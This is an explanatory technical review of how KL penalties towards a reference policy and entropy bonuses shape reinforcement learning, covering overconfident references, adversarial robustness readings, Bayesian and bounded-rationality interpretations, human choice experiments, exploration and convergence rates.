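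Galashov and colleagues therefore learn the reference, which they call a default policy, at the same time as the agent's policy. They hide some information from the default policy, because if it had everything, it could copy the agent exactly and the penalty would vanish. For a walking body, the default policy might receive the positions of the joints but not the destination, so it can only learn movements that are useful wherever the body is going. The researchers report that learning a default policy this way can significantly speed up training on some body-control and visual-maze tasks.

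Their objective has no separate entropy bonus, so hiding information is another way to stop the reference from collapsing onto the policy. It doesn't always work. In the two-door example, the shared policy gets no information about which task is running, but it still collapses while only one task offers a reward.

A fixed reference can also preserve skills the agent already has. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan study a simplified generative model with two kinds of output, old and new. Supervised training on new data alone drives the share of old outputs to zero, even if the model already represents both kinds perfectly. They analyse TTT-Discover, a reinforcement learning method that strongly favours high-reward outputs, and find that it keeps the old kind only if its KL penalty is strong enough. An entropy bonus is a poor substitute for the KL penalty because it spreads probability over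 all possible outputs, most of which belong to neither skill.

### References that are confidently wrong

A reference can do serious damage when it assigns high probability to bad actions. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied this in simulated robots in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. Engineers often build a reference by training a neural network to imitate an expert. For each situation, the network outputs a bell curve over actions with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. Rudner and colleagues found that the variance was small near the demonstrations and collapsed towards zero away from them. Ideally, it would grow in situations the expert never encountered, because the network has no demonstrations to learn from there.

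For bell curves, the KL divergence is

KL(π‖π_ref) = log(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − 1/2

where μ and σ describe the learner's policy. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the means are 0.5 apart. With σ₀ = 0.1 the divergence is 12.5, and with σ₀ = 0.01 it is about 1,297. The gradient that pulls the learner towards μ₀ grows in the same way, in proportion to 1/σ₀², so the pull is strongest exactly where the reference knows least.

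To check that the small variance was the cause, Rudner and colleagues changed only the variance of a reference whose average actions reached 60% of the best possible performance. As they lowered it from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalty and the gradients grew sharply, and returns fell or became unstable. At still smaller values, the gradients became too large for the computer to represent.

An entropy bonus meant to reduce overconfidence can be added in two places. The first is the imitation stage, so that the network learns a wider curve. Rudner and colleagues tried this with several weights. The bonus reduced the collapse, but variance was still higher near the demonstrations than away from them, which is backwards, and isolated regions of high variance appeared.

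Entropy can also be added to the reinforcement learning objective itself, as the α term. Raising a bell curve to the power w divides its variance by w, so setting α equal to β doubles the variance of the tempered reference. But α does not appear in the gradient of the cross-entropy term, which is the gradient that explodes. Suppose the reward for an action a is −5(a − 1)², so the best action is 1, and the reference has mean 0 and standard deviation σ₀. The optimal policy is then a bell curve whose mean is a weighted average of the best action, with weight 10, and the reference mean, with weight β/σ₀². With β = 0.1, the policy's mean is 0.5 when σ₀ is 0.1 but only 0.01 when σ₀ is 0.01, whatever the value of α. In the second case, raising α from 0 to 0.9 widens the policy's standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.03, but the policy still almost never chooses actions near 1.

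Moving weight from β to α weakens the pull toward the reference, but by the same factor everywhere. Undoing a hundredfold collapse in variance would require w = 0.01, which would also remove nearly all of the useful guidance from the reference near the demonstrations.

Rudner and colleagues instead replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, their method reached a stable 90% success rate within 100,000 interactions. AWAC, the previous best method, needed four times as many. In a further test on the same task, they kept the reference's average actions the same and swapped only the variances. Success reached nearly 100% with the Gaussian process variances but never exceeded 20% with those from neural networks. The neural networks already had a minimum variance of about 0.01,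 so simply setting a minimum was not enough.

The extra computing time depends on the amount of data. On one walking task, a round of training took 16 seconds instead of 12 with 1,000 data points, and 47 seconds instead of 12 with 15,000.

### Hedging against errors in the reward

The reward, like the reference, can be wrong. A regularised policy is the best choice against an imaginary adversary who can alter the rewards within certain limits. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) proves a version of this for single decisions with a KL penalty.

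Let the adversary subtract an amount Δ(a) from the reward of each action, where a negative Δ raises the reward. The limit is

Σ π_ref(a) exp(Δ(a)/β) ≤ 1

Now define q(a) = π_ref(a) exp(Δ(a)/β), so that Δ(a) = β log [q(a)/π_ref(a)]. The average amount that the policy loses is

Σ π(a)Δ(a) = βKL(π‖π_ref) − β Σ π(a) log [π(a)/q(a)]

Since q sums to at most 1, the last sum is never negative, and it is zero when q equals π. The adversary can therefore reduce the policy's average reward by at most the KL penalty, and it reaches this maximum by choosing Δ(a) = β log [π(a)/π_ref(a)]. The regularised objective is thus the policy's average reward after the worst permitted change, so the policy that maximises the objective has the highest worst-case average reward.

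In the mathematics question with α = 0 and β = 1, the adversary's best response to the optimal policy raises the reward for guessing by 0.42 and cuts the rewards for algebra and diagrams by 0.58 each. All three methods are then worth 0.42, so the agent gains nothing by changing its policy. Ortega and Lee prove that the solution always has this property. It is typical of a Nash equilibrium, a state of a game in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

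Ortega and Lee's adversary can choose any change but incurs an exponential penalty for it. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) converts the penalty into the limit above and extends the result to tasks with many steps, where the limit applies in every state. The limit allows a narrower range of errors than "robust" suggests. The adversary must offset every cut by raising another reward, so a change that only lowers rewards is never permitted. In the example, raising the reward for guessing by 0.1 lets the adversary cut the reward for diagrams, which the reference seldom uses, by up to 0.85, or the reward for algebra by up to 0.24.

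These papers treat a single regulariser, but for a single decision their result extends to both weights if T replaces β in the limit and the tempered reference π_w replaces π_ref. With α = β = 0.5, T is still 1, but raising guessing by 0.1 now allows a cut of only 0.30 to diagrams or 0.15 to algebra. The guaranteed reward rises from 0.42 to 0.59 because the tempered reference guesses less often. The entropy bonus therefore changes which errors the policy protects against, and the guarantee may cover smaller cuts.

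Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, conclude that a policy trained with only an entropy bonus is not robust for the reward used in training. Such a policy is robust only to reward changes that satisfy Σ exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ 1, and with two or more actions this excludes an unchanged reward, where Δ(a) = 0 for every action. Brekelmans and colleagues instead write the bonus as a KL penalty towards the uniform policy, which differs from it only by a constant. This change brings the original reward back into the set of rewards the policy is robust to.

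Eysenbach and Levine also prove a robustness result for changes in the environment itself, such as a heavier object or a different response to a push. The result requires training on a more pessimistic reward, which adds the logarithm of the original reward, scaled by the length of the task, to a bonus for visiting states where the next outcome is unpredictable. Calculating that bonus usually requires a good model of the environment. They acknowledge that the changes covered differ from those engineers usually consider, and that the policy may not be robust to the usual ones.

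Their experiments show a practical benefit, at least for entropy. In one, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and the experimenters then put an obstacle in the way. The policy trained with an entropy bonus had learned many routes and often got past the obstacle, while the one trained without it almost always hit the obstacle. The two policies came from different algorithms, though, so the bonus may not explain the whole gap. In a cleaner test, the experimenters varied only the entropy weight and knocked the puck sideways partway through. Only the policy with the largest weight coped with the bigger knocks.

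In a third task, the robot had to insert a peg in a hole, and the experimenters searched for the most harmful way to move the hole. Both policies succeeded when the shift was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the entropy-trained policy succeeded, and beyond that neither did. None of these experiments included an informative reference, so they don't show how much of the benefit would remain under a strong KL penalty towards a policy that takes only one route.

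### Reading the objective as Bayesian inference

With a KL penalty alone, the optimal policy is a Bayesian update of the reference. Korbak and colleagues (2022) derive this for language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, using the control-as-inference framework, which they credit to Levine (2018). The evidence for the update is an imagined observation that the reply is "optimal", whose probability is proportional to exp(r/β).

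Maximising the objective is the same as minimising KL(π‖π*), which is variational inference, a standard way of approximating the updated distribution, or posterior. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) points out that this explains the penalty, which comes from the prior. A larger β means treating the reward as weaker evidence.

The interpretation depends on treating reward as the logarithm of a probability, which is a modelling choice and not evidence that the reward is accurate. It also describes the end point of training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of the risks of predictive AI systems, warns that explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training at the same KL divergence. It cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which the penalty increased the reward used in training at a given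 divergence, but not the true reward.

Adding an entropy bonus weakens the effect of both the prior and the reward. In the mathematics question with β = 0.5, adding α = 0.5 lowers the prior odds of guessing over drawing a diagram from 14:1 to about 3.7:1. The reward then shifts those odds towards diagrams by a factor of about 2.7 instead of 7.4.

Ordinary Bayesian reasoning gives no reason to temper a prior that one believes. Tempering makes sense if the reference is overconfident, because it shrinks every log-odds by the same proportion. It therefore suits a consistently overconfident language model better than the imitation networks of Rudner and colleagues, whose overconfidence varied with distance from the demonstrations.

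## Can the entropy weight be read as a measure of bounded rationality?

Bounded rationality is the study of decisions under limited time, memory or computing power, and it goes back to the economist Herbert Simon's work in the 1940s and 1950s. One branch uses an objective with a KL penalty and treats the temperature as a measure of how much deliberation an agent can do. This interpretation is straightforward with only one weight. With two weights, the temperature is the sum T = α + β, so α on its own does not measure rationality.

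### Deliberation as a change of policy

In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent takes the action with the highest expected reward, regardless of the effort needed to find it. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, subtract a penalty for that effort. The agent starts with a prior policy, which describes how it would choose without deliberating. Deliberation turns the prior into a better policy, and the penalty is proportional to the KL divergence between the two. The agent therefore maximises E[r] − βKL(π‖π_ref), with the prior as the reference and α = 0.

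In this reading, β is the amount of reward deducted for each unit of deliberation. Papers in this field usually use 1/β, called the inverse temperature. When the inverse temperature is zero, the agent acts on its prior. As it grows, the agent approaches perfect rationality. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe it as setting the exchange rate between bits of information and units of reward. They assume that this single number can represent all the limits on an agent's thinking.

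### From a limit on bits to a price per bit

The penalty can be derived from a fixed limit. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, consider an agent that can move only a certain distance K from its prior:

maximise E[r] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ K

To turn the limit into a penalty, choose β so that the policy π* that maximises E[r] − βKL(π‖π_ref) has a divergence of exactly K. No policy scores higher than π* on the penalised objective, so for every policy π

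E_π[r] ≤ E_π*[r] + β[KL(π‖π_ref) − K]

If π is within the limit, the term in brackets is zero or negative, so its reward is no higher than that of π*. Therefore π*, the best policy with the penalty, is also the best policy within the limit.

For example, suppose a driver normally takes the main road three days out of four and a back road on the fourth. Today the back road is worth 1 and the main road 0. The table shows the best policy for several limits, with the divergence in bits.

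| Limit K (bits) | Takes the back road | Average reward | β | Reward per extra bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.25 | infinite | – |
| 0.21 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 0.79 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the rate at which reward rises as the limit increases, and it equals β times the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693). Deliberation has diminishing returns. The first 0.25 of extra reward requires 0.21 bits, the next 0.25 requires 0.58 bits and the last 0.25 requires 1.21 bits. Raising the limit above 2 bits does not increase reward any further.

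A limit on information and a fixed weight β give the same policy for one problem, but they respond differently when the stakes change. Suppose the back road's advantage doubles from 1 to 2. A driver with a fixed limit of 0.21 bits still takes it half the time, and β rises to 1.82. A driver with β fixed at 0.91 now takes it 75% of the time. A fixed limit suits an agent whose capacity is capped, while a fixed weight suits one that can think harder when more is at stake.

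### Why the cost is logarithmic

Ortega and Braun's theory also has to justify using KL divergence to measure the resources that deliberation uses. An early version, *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), appeals to physics. Every real decision-maker is a physical system, so processing information always involves a physical process that uses resources.

Ortega and colleagues give a more concrete argument, which treats deliberation as random search. The agent samples from the options it is considering until one falls in a target set. If the target makes up a fraction p of those options, the search takes 1/p samples on average. They then require three things of the cost:

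1. It depends only on p, and changes continuously with it.
2. Smaller targets cost more.
3. When the agent narrows its options in two stages, the costs of the stages add up.

Since the fractions p and q of two successive stages multiply, the third requirement means that f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). Only negative multiples of the logarithm meet all three requirements. A target that makes up one eighth of the options takes eight samples on average to find, and f(1/8) is 3 bits, the same as for halving the options three times.

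To get from sets to policies, Ortega and colleagues represent the prior and the final policy as nested sets of possibilities. The cost of narrowing the prior to the final policy then splits into the average cost of the individual choices and a KL divergence. They define the utility of a choice as the negative of its cost, up to a constant. Utility and effort therefore share a scale by definition, so the argument does not show that an independently given reward, such as money, must be exchanged for bits at a constant rate.

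### Two routes from economics

Economists derived similar formulas from different limitations. Mattsson and Weibull (2002), in *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality*, assume that carrying out a decision takes effort. The agent may know which action is best but must work to avoid mistakes, and the cost of this effort is subtracted from its reward. A particular cost function leads to the multinomial logit model, in which an action's probability is proportional to exp(r/T). This is also the optimal policy when the only regulariser is an entropy bonus, with T = α.

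In an earlier version of the paper, Mattsson and Weibull point out that their approach adjusts utility for the number of alternatives. For example, if effort is measured as the KL divergence from the uniform policy, four identical options worth 0 each are worth 0 together. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, they would be worth log 4, or about 1.39, even though the agent gains nothing from having four of them. Mattsson and Weibull also offer their model as a foundation for quantal response models, which describe imperfect play in games.

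Matějka and McKay (2011), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, start from ignorance about the options. Their example is an employer who can interview candidates before hiring one. Finding out more is costly, so the employer has to decide what to ask and when to stop. If the cost is proportional to the information gained, as Shannon's theory measures it, the best strategy is

π(a|s) ∝ P(a) exp(r(a, s)/β)

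where s is the true state of affairs and P(a) is how often the agent takes action a on average over all states. P(a) plays the part of the reference policy, but the agent determines it through its own choices.

*Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (Genewein and Braun, 2013) connects this result to Ortega and Braun's theory. In this paper, the agent picks its prior before it knows which task it will face. The best prior is the average of its policies across tasks, and Distral fits its shared policy in the same way. The average KL divergence from this prior then equals the mutual information between task and action, which measures how much the agent's actions reveal about its task.

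Their example has two equally likely tasks. One action earns 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, another does the reverse, and a third, the compromise, earns 0.7 in both. When β is small, the agent takes the specialised action for each task. At a β of about 0.55, it switches abruptly to always taking the compromise. Just below that point, by the formula, it chooses the right specialised action 86% of the time and never the compromise. With a fixed prior, the policy would change gradually and not drop any action that the prior includes.

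| Account | What the agent lacks | What is costly | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega and Braun | Resources to find the best action | Changing the prior policy | Given in advance |
| Mattsson and Weibull | Perfect control over its actions | Avoiding mistakes | Uniform, in the logit case |
| Matějka and McKay | Knowledge of the rewards | Learning about the rewards | Determined by the agent's own choices |

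### What a separate entropy weight adds

With both weights, the agent has two priors. Since the entropy bonus is a KL penalty towards the uniform policy plus a constant, the regularisation for a choice among n actions is

αH(π) − βKL(π‖π_ref) = α log n − αKL(π‖uniform) − βKL(π‖π_ref)

The agent's objective penalises divergence from uniform choice with weight α and divergence from habit with weight β. These two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty, with weight T, on divergence from the tempered reference, which is the weighted geometric mean of the two priors.

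Suppose the driver's penalty is 0.3 per bit of departure from a coin flip and 0.3 per bit of departure from habit. Taking the back road 75% of the time is 0.19 bits from a coin flip and 0.79 bits from habit, so the total penalty is 0.29. The lowest possible penalty is 0.03, for taking the back road 37% of the time. It is above zero because no policy can match two different priors at once. With a single prior, an agent that doesn't deliberate has no penalty.

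Whether uniform choice is a sensible starting point depends on what the agent already knows. *A space of goals* (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2021) discusses a measure of cognitive cost that starts from the uniform policy. In a grid where the goal always lies to the north or east, only two of the four moves are ever useful, but the measure does not account for the agent's knowledge of this. If the agent chooses evenly between north and east, its cognitive cost is 1 bit per step relative to the uniform policy, but zero relative to a prior that has learned to use only those two moves.

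If the two theories are combined, β could measure how hard it is to depart from habit, as in Ortega and Braun's theory, and α how hard it is to act precisely, as in Mattsson and Weibull's. A tired pianist, for example, might find it hard both to change a practised fingering and to hit any chosen key accurately. This interpretation is a conjecture, and the experiments described below do not test it.

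T sets the strength of the penalty on deliberation in every case, so α alone measures irrationality only when β is zero. Otherwise, raising α penalises deliberation more heavily but also moves the prior towards uniform choice, which can increase the reward. With β = 2 and α = 0, the driver takes the back road 35% of the time. Raising α to 2 increases this to 43%, and the average reward rises by the same amount. This happens because the driver's habit favoured the worse road, and the entropy bonus weakened that habit more than it weakened the effect of the reward.

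An agent that can barely deliberate falls back on the tempered reference, which is habit when α is zero and uniform choice when β is zero. Experiments that put people under time pressure can therefore show which prior they fall back on.

### Human choices under time pressure

Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, gave 30 people visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles, and the participant had to colour three central circles so that at least one matched in every patch. Only one of the eight possible answers was right. After 90 training trials of 10 seconds each, participants did 285 test trials that lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing in advance how long each would last.

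For each participant, Ortega and Stocker estimated a prior from the overall frequency of each answer, a set of utilities for each puzzle, and an inverse temperature for each duration. Participants' choices were closer to the prior when they had less time. The average error of the fit was 0.035 bits, compared with 0.050 bits for a model with a uniform prior. In the notation with two weights, they compared w = 1 with w = 0 and did not test values in between. The inverse temperature rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time available, so each doubling of time added about the same amount.

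The comparison favours habit over uniform choice, but the test was not demanding. The prior came from the same choices the model was fitted to, and the error measures how well the model fits those choices rather than how well it predicts new ones.

Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, designed tasks to reveal the influence of a prior. Their 200 online participants learned which of three keys to press for each of three images. By policy compression, they mean giving up reward for a simpler policy, where key presses depend less on the image shown. They measured simplicity by the mutual information between images and key presses. The optimal policy has the same form as Matějka and McKay's.

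In the first task, one image appeared three times as often as each of the others. When people made a mistake on a rare image, they tended to press the key that was right for the common one, even though the other wrong key was equally likely to earn a reward. The effect was small, with a Cohen's d (the average difference divided by its standard deviation) of 0.25 for one rare image and 0.15 for the other. In the second task, one key was correct for all three images, and two of the images also had another key that was just as good. People preferred the shared key, with effect sizes of 0.31 and 0.34.

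The third task tested time pressure. Two images shared a correct key, and the third had its own. When the researchers cut the time limit from 2 seconds to 1, both the mutual information (d = 0.50) and the average reward (d = 0.49) fell. On the third image, people pressed the shared key by mistake more often (d = 0.32), while the corresponding errors on the other two images did not change significantly. More uniform choice would have increased errors on all three.

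Lai and Gershman also tested two rival models, a standard reinforcement learner and one with added working memory, and neither predicted these biases. Several versions of policy compression fitted the data about equally well, so the researchers chose among them by how closely each reproduced the course of learning. The results therefore support the influence of habit more strongly than any specific account of the limit. A simple tendency to repeat frequent key presses could cause similar biases, although Lai and Gershman attribute such repetition to limited capacity. As evidence, they report that in the first task, greater bias was associated with more reward among people with simpler policies (r = 0.32) but not among people with more complex ones.

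### Separating temperature from preferences

Choices alone do not determine the temperature. A driver who takes the back road 75% of the time might value it 1 more than the main road with β = 0.46, or 2 more with β = 0.91. Ortega and Stocker acknowledge that infinitely many such combinations fit their data equally well. They fixed the scale by setting the inverse temperature to 1 for a one-second decision, so their results show how the inverse temperature changes with decision time but not its absolute size.

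Even these relative changes depend on assuming that a person's preferences stay the same while the time limit varies. Ortega and Stocker assume that participants settled their preferences in training and did not change them much during the test. This is plausible for puzzles with one correct answer, but less plausible if people under pressure also care less about the outcome.

Another response is to measure the information directly, as Lai and Gershman do by calculating mutual information from the frequencies of images and key presses. This requires no utility scale. The temperature is hard to interpret as a personal trait even when the rewards are known, because it also depends on the task. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, a study of mice, notes that both the animal's capacity limit and the structure of the task determine its inverse temperature.

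The reference exponent w is easier to identify than α or β. When two options have equal rewards, the log-odds of choosing one over the other are w times the log-odds under the reference, whatever the utility scale. An experimenter who knows the reference could therefore estimate w from such pairs. Separating α from β would also require T, which depends on that scale.

### Duplicate options

The ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on their rewards and reference probabilities, not on what other actions are available. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the classic objection to it, a commuter finds a car and a red bus equally good and takes each half the time. If the city adds a blue bus that differs from the red one only in colour, a model with a uniform reference predicts that the car's share will fall from 50% to 33%.

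A better reference policy avoids this result by splitting the red bus's original half between the two buses, so the car keeps its 50%. Ortega and colleagues prove that dividing an option in this way also leaves the effort of deciding unchanged. In Matějka and McKay's theory, the agent treats duplicates as a single option without being told to. Its prior also depends on the whole set of options, so a new option can change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two existing ones.

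Adding a separate entropy bonus brings the problem back. With α = β, the tempered reference gives the car 41% and each bus 29%, because the buses are two separate options under the uniform policy. Anyone who interprets α as a cognitive cost must therefore explain why the agent counts options one way rather than another.

The logit form comes from using Shannon's measure. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that with other information costs, rational inattention can produce the choice probabilities of any additive random utility model, a broad family that includes logit. Many models in this family lack the independence property, so if people's choices violate it, Shannon's cost function may be wrong even if people do face an information cost.

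### Is the regularised problem any easier?

An agent that subtracts a penalty for thinking from its reward still has to solve an optimisation problem. Computing the normaliser Z exactly requires the reward of every action, as does finding the best action by exhaustive search. If the agent also tries to account for the computation needed to solve this new problem, it faces another optimisation problem, and so on without end.

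Ortega and colleagues accept this objection to agents that reason about their own costs, and avoid it by reinterpreting the formula. Their agent tries to maximise reward until something interrupts it. It doesn't know when this will happen and never weighs reward against cost. To an outside observer, its unfinished solution looks like the one that maximises reward minus some cost.

They also show that an agent can act on the optimal policy without computing it. The agent draws an action from its prior and accepts it with probability exp([r(a) − r_max]/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. If it rejects the action, it draws again. With β = 0.91, the driver always accepts the back road and accepts the main road a third of the time. The driver needs two draws on average and takes each road with probability one half, which matches the optimal policy.

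In a simulation with a million possible policies, the number the agent inspected rose roughly in proportion to the inverse temperature. The total number of policies made no difference as long as the distribution of rewards stayed the same. But the search can be long if good actions are rare under the prior. If only one action in a million has any value, an almost perfectly rational agent needs about a million draws.

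The agent must also know a ceiling for the reward. If the driver assumes a ceiling of 2 when the true maximum is 1, the method still gives the right probabilities but takes six draws instead of two. If the assumed ceiling is too low, the probabilities may be wrong.

An entropy bonus makes this method harder to use. An agent can sample from its habits by following them, but when both weights are in use, it must sample from the tempered reference instead. For a language model, this means tempering the probabilities of whole replies, which takes considerable extra computation.

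### Whether bits measure real effort

The KL divergence measures how much a policy changes, which may have little to do with the work needed to find the change. Finding one name in a sorted list of 1,024 takes about 512 checks on average if we read from the top, but only about 10 if we repeatedly halve the list. Both searches reduce the uncertainty by 10 bits. Similarly, going from a uniform prior over eight answers to the one right answer gives a KL divergence of 3 bits, whether the puzzle is trivial or very hard.

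Even for the sampling method above, effort does not rise in proportion to the KL divergence. Taking the back road 50% of the time requires two draws on average, with a KL divergence of 0.21 bits. Taking it 75% of the time requires three draws, with a divergence of 0.79 bits, and always taking it requires four, with a divergence of 2 bits.

Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, argue that the KL divergence can stand in for any resource because every resource cost must rise with the amount of information processed. This supports using the KL divergence to rank costs within a given method, but not assuming that every bit costs the same. Their later paper, *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019), makes a more limited claim. It allows many different cost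 functions and suggests that the KL divergence may represent the minimum cost across all methods.

Their reason concerns decisions made in stages, such as choosing a restaurant and then a dish. For the wider family of cost functions they study, deciding in stages can have a lower total cost than deciding all at once. The KL cost is the same either way, so splitting the decision into stages cannot reduce it. In this interpretation, KL is an ideal benchmark, and a real agent's costs could be much higher.

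Human response times show a similar gap. Lai and Gershman report that in their earlier work, people with simpler policies responded faster. But in the first task of their 2024 study, people responded faster when one image was more common, although the mutual information did not change significantly. In some conditions, response times also kept falling during learning while policies became more complex. To explain response times, their model needs a second term, the entropy of the policy, because people respond more slowly when they are less certain what to do.

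### The free energy of active inference

Ortega and Braun call their objective the free energy, a term from thermodynamics. Active inference, a theory of the brain developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, uses the same term for a quantity that agents minimise. In its basic form, this is

F = KL(q‖prior) − E_q[log p(observation | cause)]

where q is the agent's belief about the hidden causes of what it observes. Dividing the bounded-rational objective by β and reversing its sign gives KL(π‖π_ref) − E[r]/β, which has the same structure. Gottwald and Braun note the connection in their 2018 paper, but say that the two differ in interpretation and in some formal respects.

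One difference is that q describes the agent's beliefs, while π describes its actions. Another is that Bayes' rule sets the weight between the two terms to 1 in active inference, so minimising F without restrictions gives the exact Bayesian belief. In bounded rationality, β represents limited resources, and even an agent that optimises its objective perfectly will often take inferior actions.

Active inference also usually represents preferences as expectations about future observations, instead of using a separate reward. It chooses actions by their expected free energy, which favours actions whose observations would reduce the agent's uncertainty. The bounded-rational objective has no such term, so its randomness comes from the penalty on deliberation and does not direct the agent towards informative actions.

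## Does a larger entropy weight make an agent explore better?

A larger entropy weight α makes an agent's actions more varied, and it can stop the agent from settling on one action too early. It does not lead the agent towards things it hasn't seen. Researchers use the word "exploration" for all three, so whether entropy improves exploration depends on which meaning is intended.

Early work on entropy aimed to keep policies from becoming deterministic too quickly. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, credit Williams and Peng with the first study of how entropy affects policy optimisation, in 1991. A3C used an entropy bonus for the same purpose in 2016. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a 2018 algorithm popular in simulated robotics, also includes the entropy of later steps in its action values, and one version adjusts α automatically.

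### A corridor that random actions rarely cross

For example, an agent might start at one end of a corridor 20 steps long, with a reward of 1 at the far end. At each step it presses one of two buttons. One moves it forward and the other sends it back to the start, and which button does which varies along the corridor. An episode lasts 20 steps, so the agent earns the reward only if it presses the correct button all 20 times. If it presses at random, it succeeds in about one in a million episodes (1 in 2²⁰).

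Raising α does not improve these odds. Until the agent first reaches the reward, every action appears to be worth zero, so the optimal policy with an entropy bonus is uniform whether α is 0.01 or 10.

Random presses also leave most of the corridor unvisited. At any moment, the agent has at most a one in a thousand chance of being ten or more steps in. Taricco separates the entropy of an agent's actions from the entropy of the states and actions it visits, and links the second to coverage of the environment. Random presses in the corridor maximise the entropy of the agent's actions, but the entropy of the states and actions it visits stays low.

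An agent that seeks out the unknown does far better. If it remembers what each button did, follows the known way forward and then presses an untried button, every failed episode rules out at least one wrong button, and the agent reaches the reward within 21 episodes. The entropy bonus, by contrast, does not shrink with experience, so the agent gets as much for acting randomly in a place it has visited a thousand times as in a new one.

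A high α also lowers performance after the agent has found the reward. With an entropy bonus alone, the optimal policy gives each sequence of 20 presses a probability proportional to exp(R/α), where R is the sequence's total reward. There are more than a million sequences besides the rewarded one. The optimal policy reaches the reward 99.8% of the time at α = 0.05, but only 2% of the time at α = 0.1.

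The corridor is hard because a wrong button sends the agent back to the start. If it moved the agent back only one step, and episodes had no time limit, random presses would reach the far end in 420 steps on average. Whether random actions explore well enough therefore depends on how much progress a mistake undoes.

### Escaping a poor choice

Entropy has a clearer benefit when the policy has become nearly certain of the wrong action. Most policies compute a score for each action and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates and rescales them. Suppose a good action is worth 1 and a bad one 0, and the policy takes the good one with probability p. If training follows the exact gradient, the log-odds x = log[p/(1 − p)] change at the rate

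dx/dt = 2p(1 − p)(1 − αx)

When the policy is nearly certain, p(1 − p) is tiny, so learning almost stops even if the policy favours the wrong action. At p = 0.1%, x is −6.9, and a bonus with α = 0.2 makes learning 2.4 times as fast. The table gives the training time for two stages, in arbitrary units.

| Probability of the good action | Time with α = 0 | Time with α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 50% | 506 | 236 |
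| From 50% to 95% | 12 | 21 |

The bonus more than halves the time needed to recover from the wrong choice. Once the good action is more likely, however, it slows learning because it pulls the policy back towards an even choice. It also limits the probability of the good action to at most 99.3%.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove general convergence rates for tabular problems, in which the policy has separate scores for every state. They assume exact gradients, so there is no sampling error. Without an entropy bonus, the gap to the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. They also prove a matching lower bound, so this rate cannot be improved in general. With the bonus, the gap shrinks exponentially.

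The exponential rate describes how fast the policy approaches the optimum of the regularised objective, which is a different policy from the one that earns the most reward. In the two-action example, the log-odds approach their final value at a rate of 2αp(1 − p), where p is now the probability of the good action under the regularised optimum. With α = 0.5, the rate is 0.105, but the regularised optimum takes the good action only 88% of the time. With α = 0.2, it takes the good action 99.3% of the time, but the policy approaches it about 40 times more slowly.

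*Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) extends the exponential result to continuous states and actions. The proof covers softmax policies whose scores are linear in a fixed set of features. It assumes that the features can represent the regularised action values, apart from a term that depends only on the state. It also assumes that training follows the gradient continuously instead of in separate steps.

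### How much reward the bonus gives up

The policy that maximises the regularised objective earns a total discounted reward at most α log n / (1 − γ) below the highest possible, where α is the entropy weight, n is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor. This is because it scores at least as well on the regularised objective as the policy with the highest reward does, and its entropy bonus is at most α log n per step.

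With four actions, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the loss can be at most 13.9. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so the possible loss is substantial. Reducing α towards zero during training removes this possible loss.

*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) derives almost the same limit, γα log n / (1 − γ), for the lasting error in the action values. Hussing and colleagues wanted high entropy for a different reason, to make separate training runs produce similar behaviour. But they found that raising the temperature alone can make optimisation harder, because it amplifies errors in the estimated values of actions that are poorly represented in the agent's data.

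Their method instead sets a temperature for each state, which is high where two value networks disagree and falls as they converge. Across 18 control tasks, this reduced the divergence between runs by two orders of magnitude without lowering performance, although the agents needed somewhat more data to learn.

### Smoother optimisation landscapes

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether entropy helps even when the agent has nothing left to discover. Their agent started in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid, with a better reward in the corner below and a worse one in the corner to the right. They calculated the gradient exactly from the rules of the grid, so the agent didn't have to find the rewards by chance. Without an entropy bonus, about 25% of random starting policies still ended up at the worse reward, but none did with a bonus that shrank during training.

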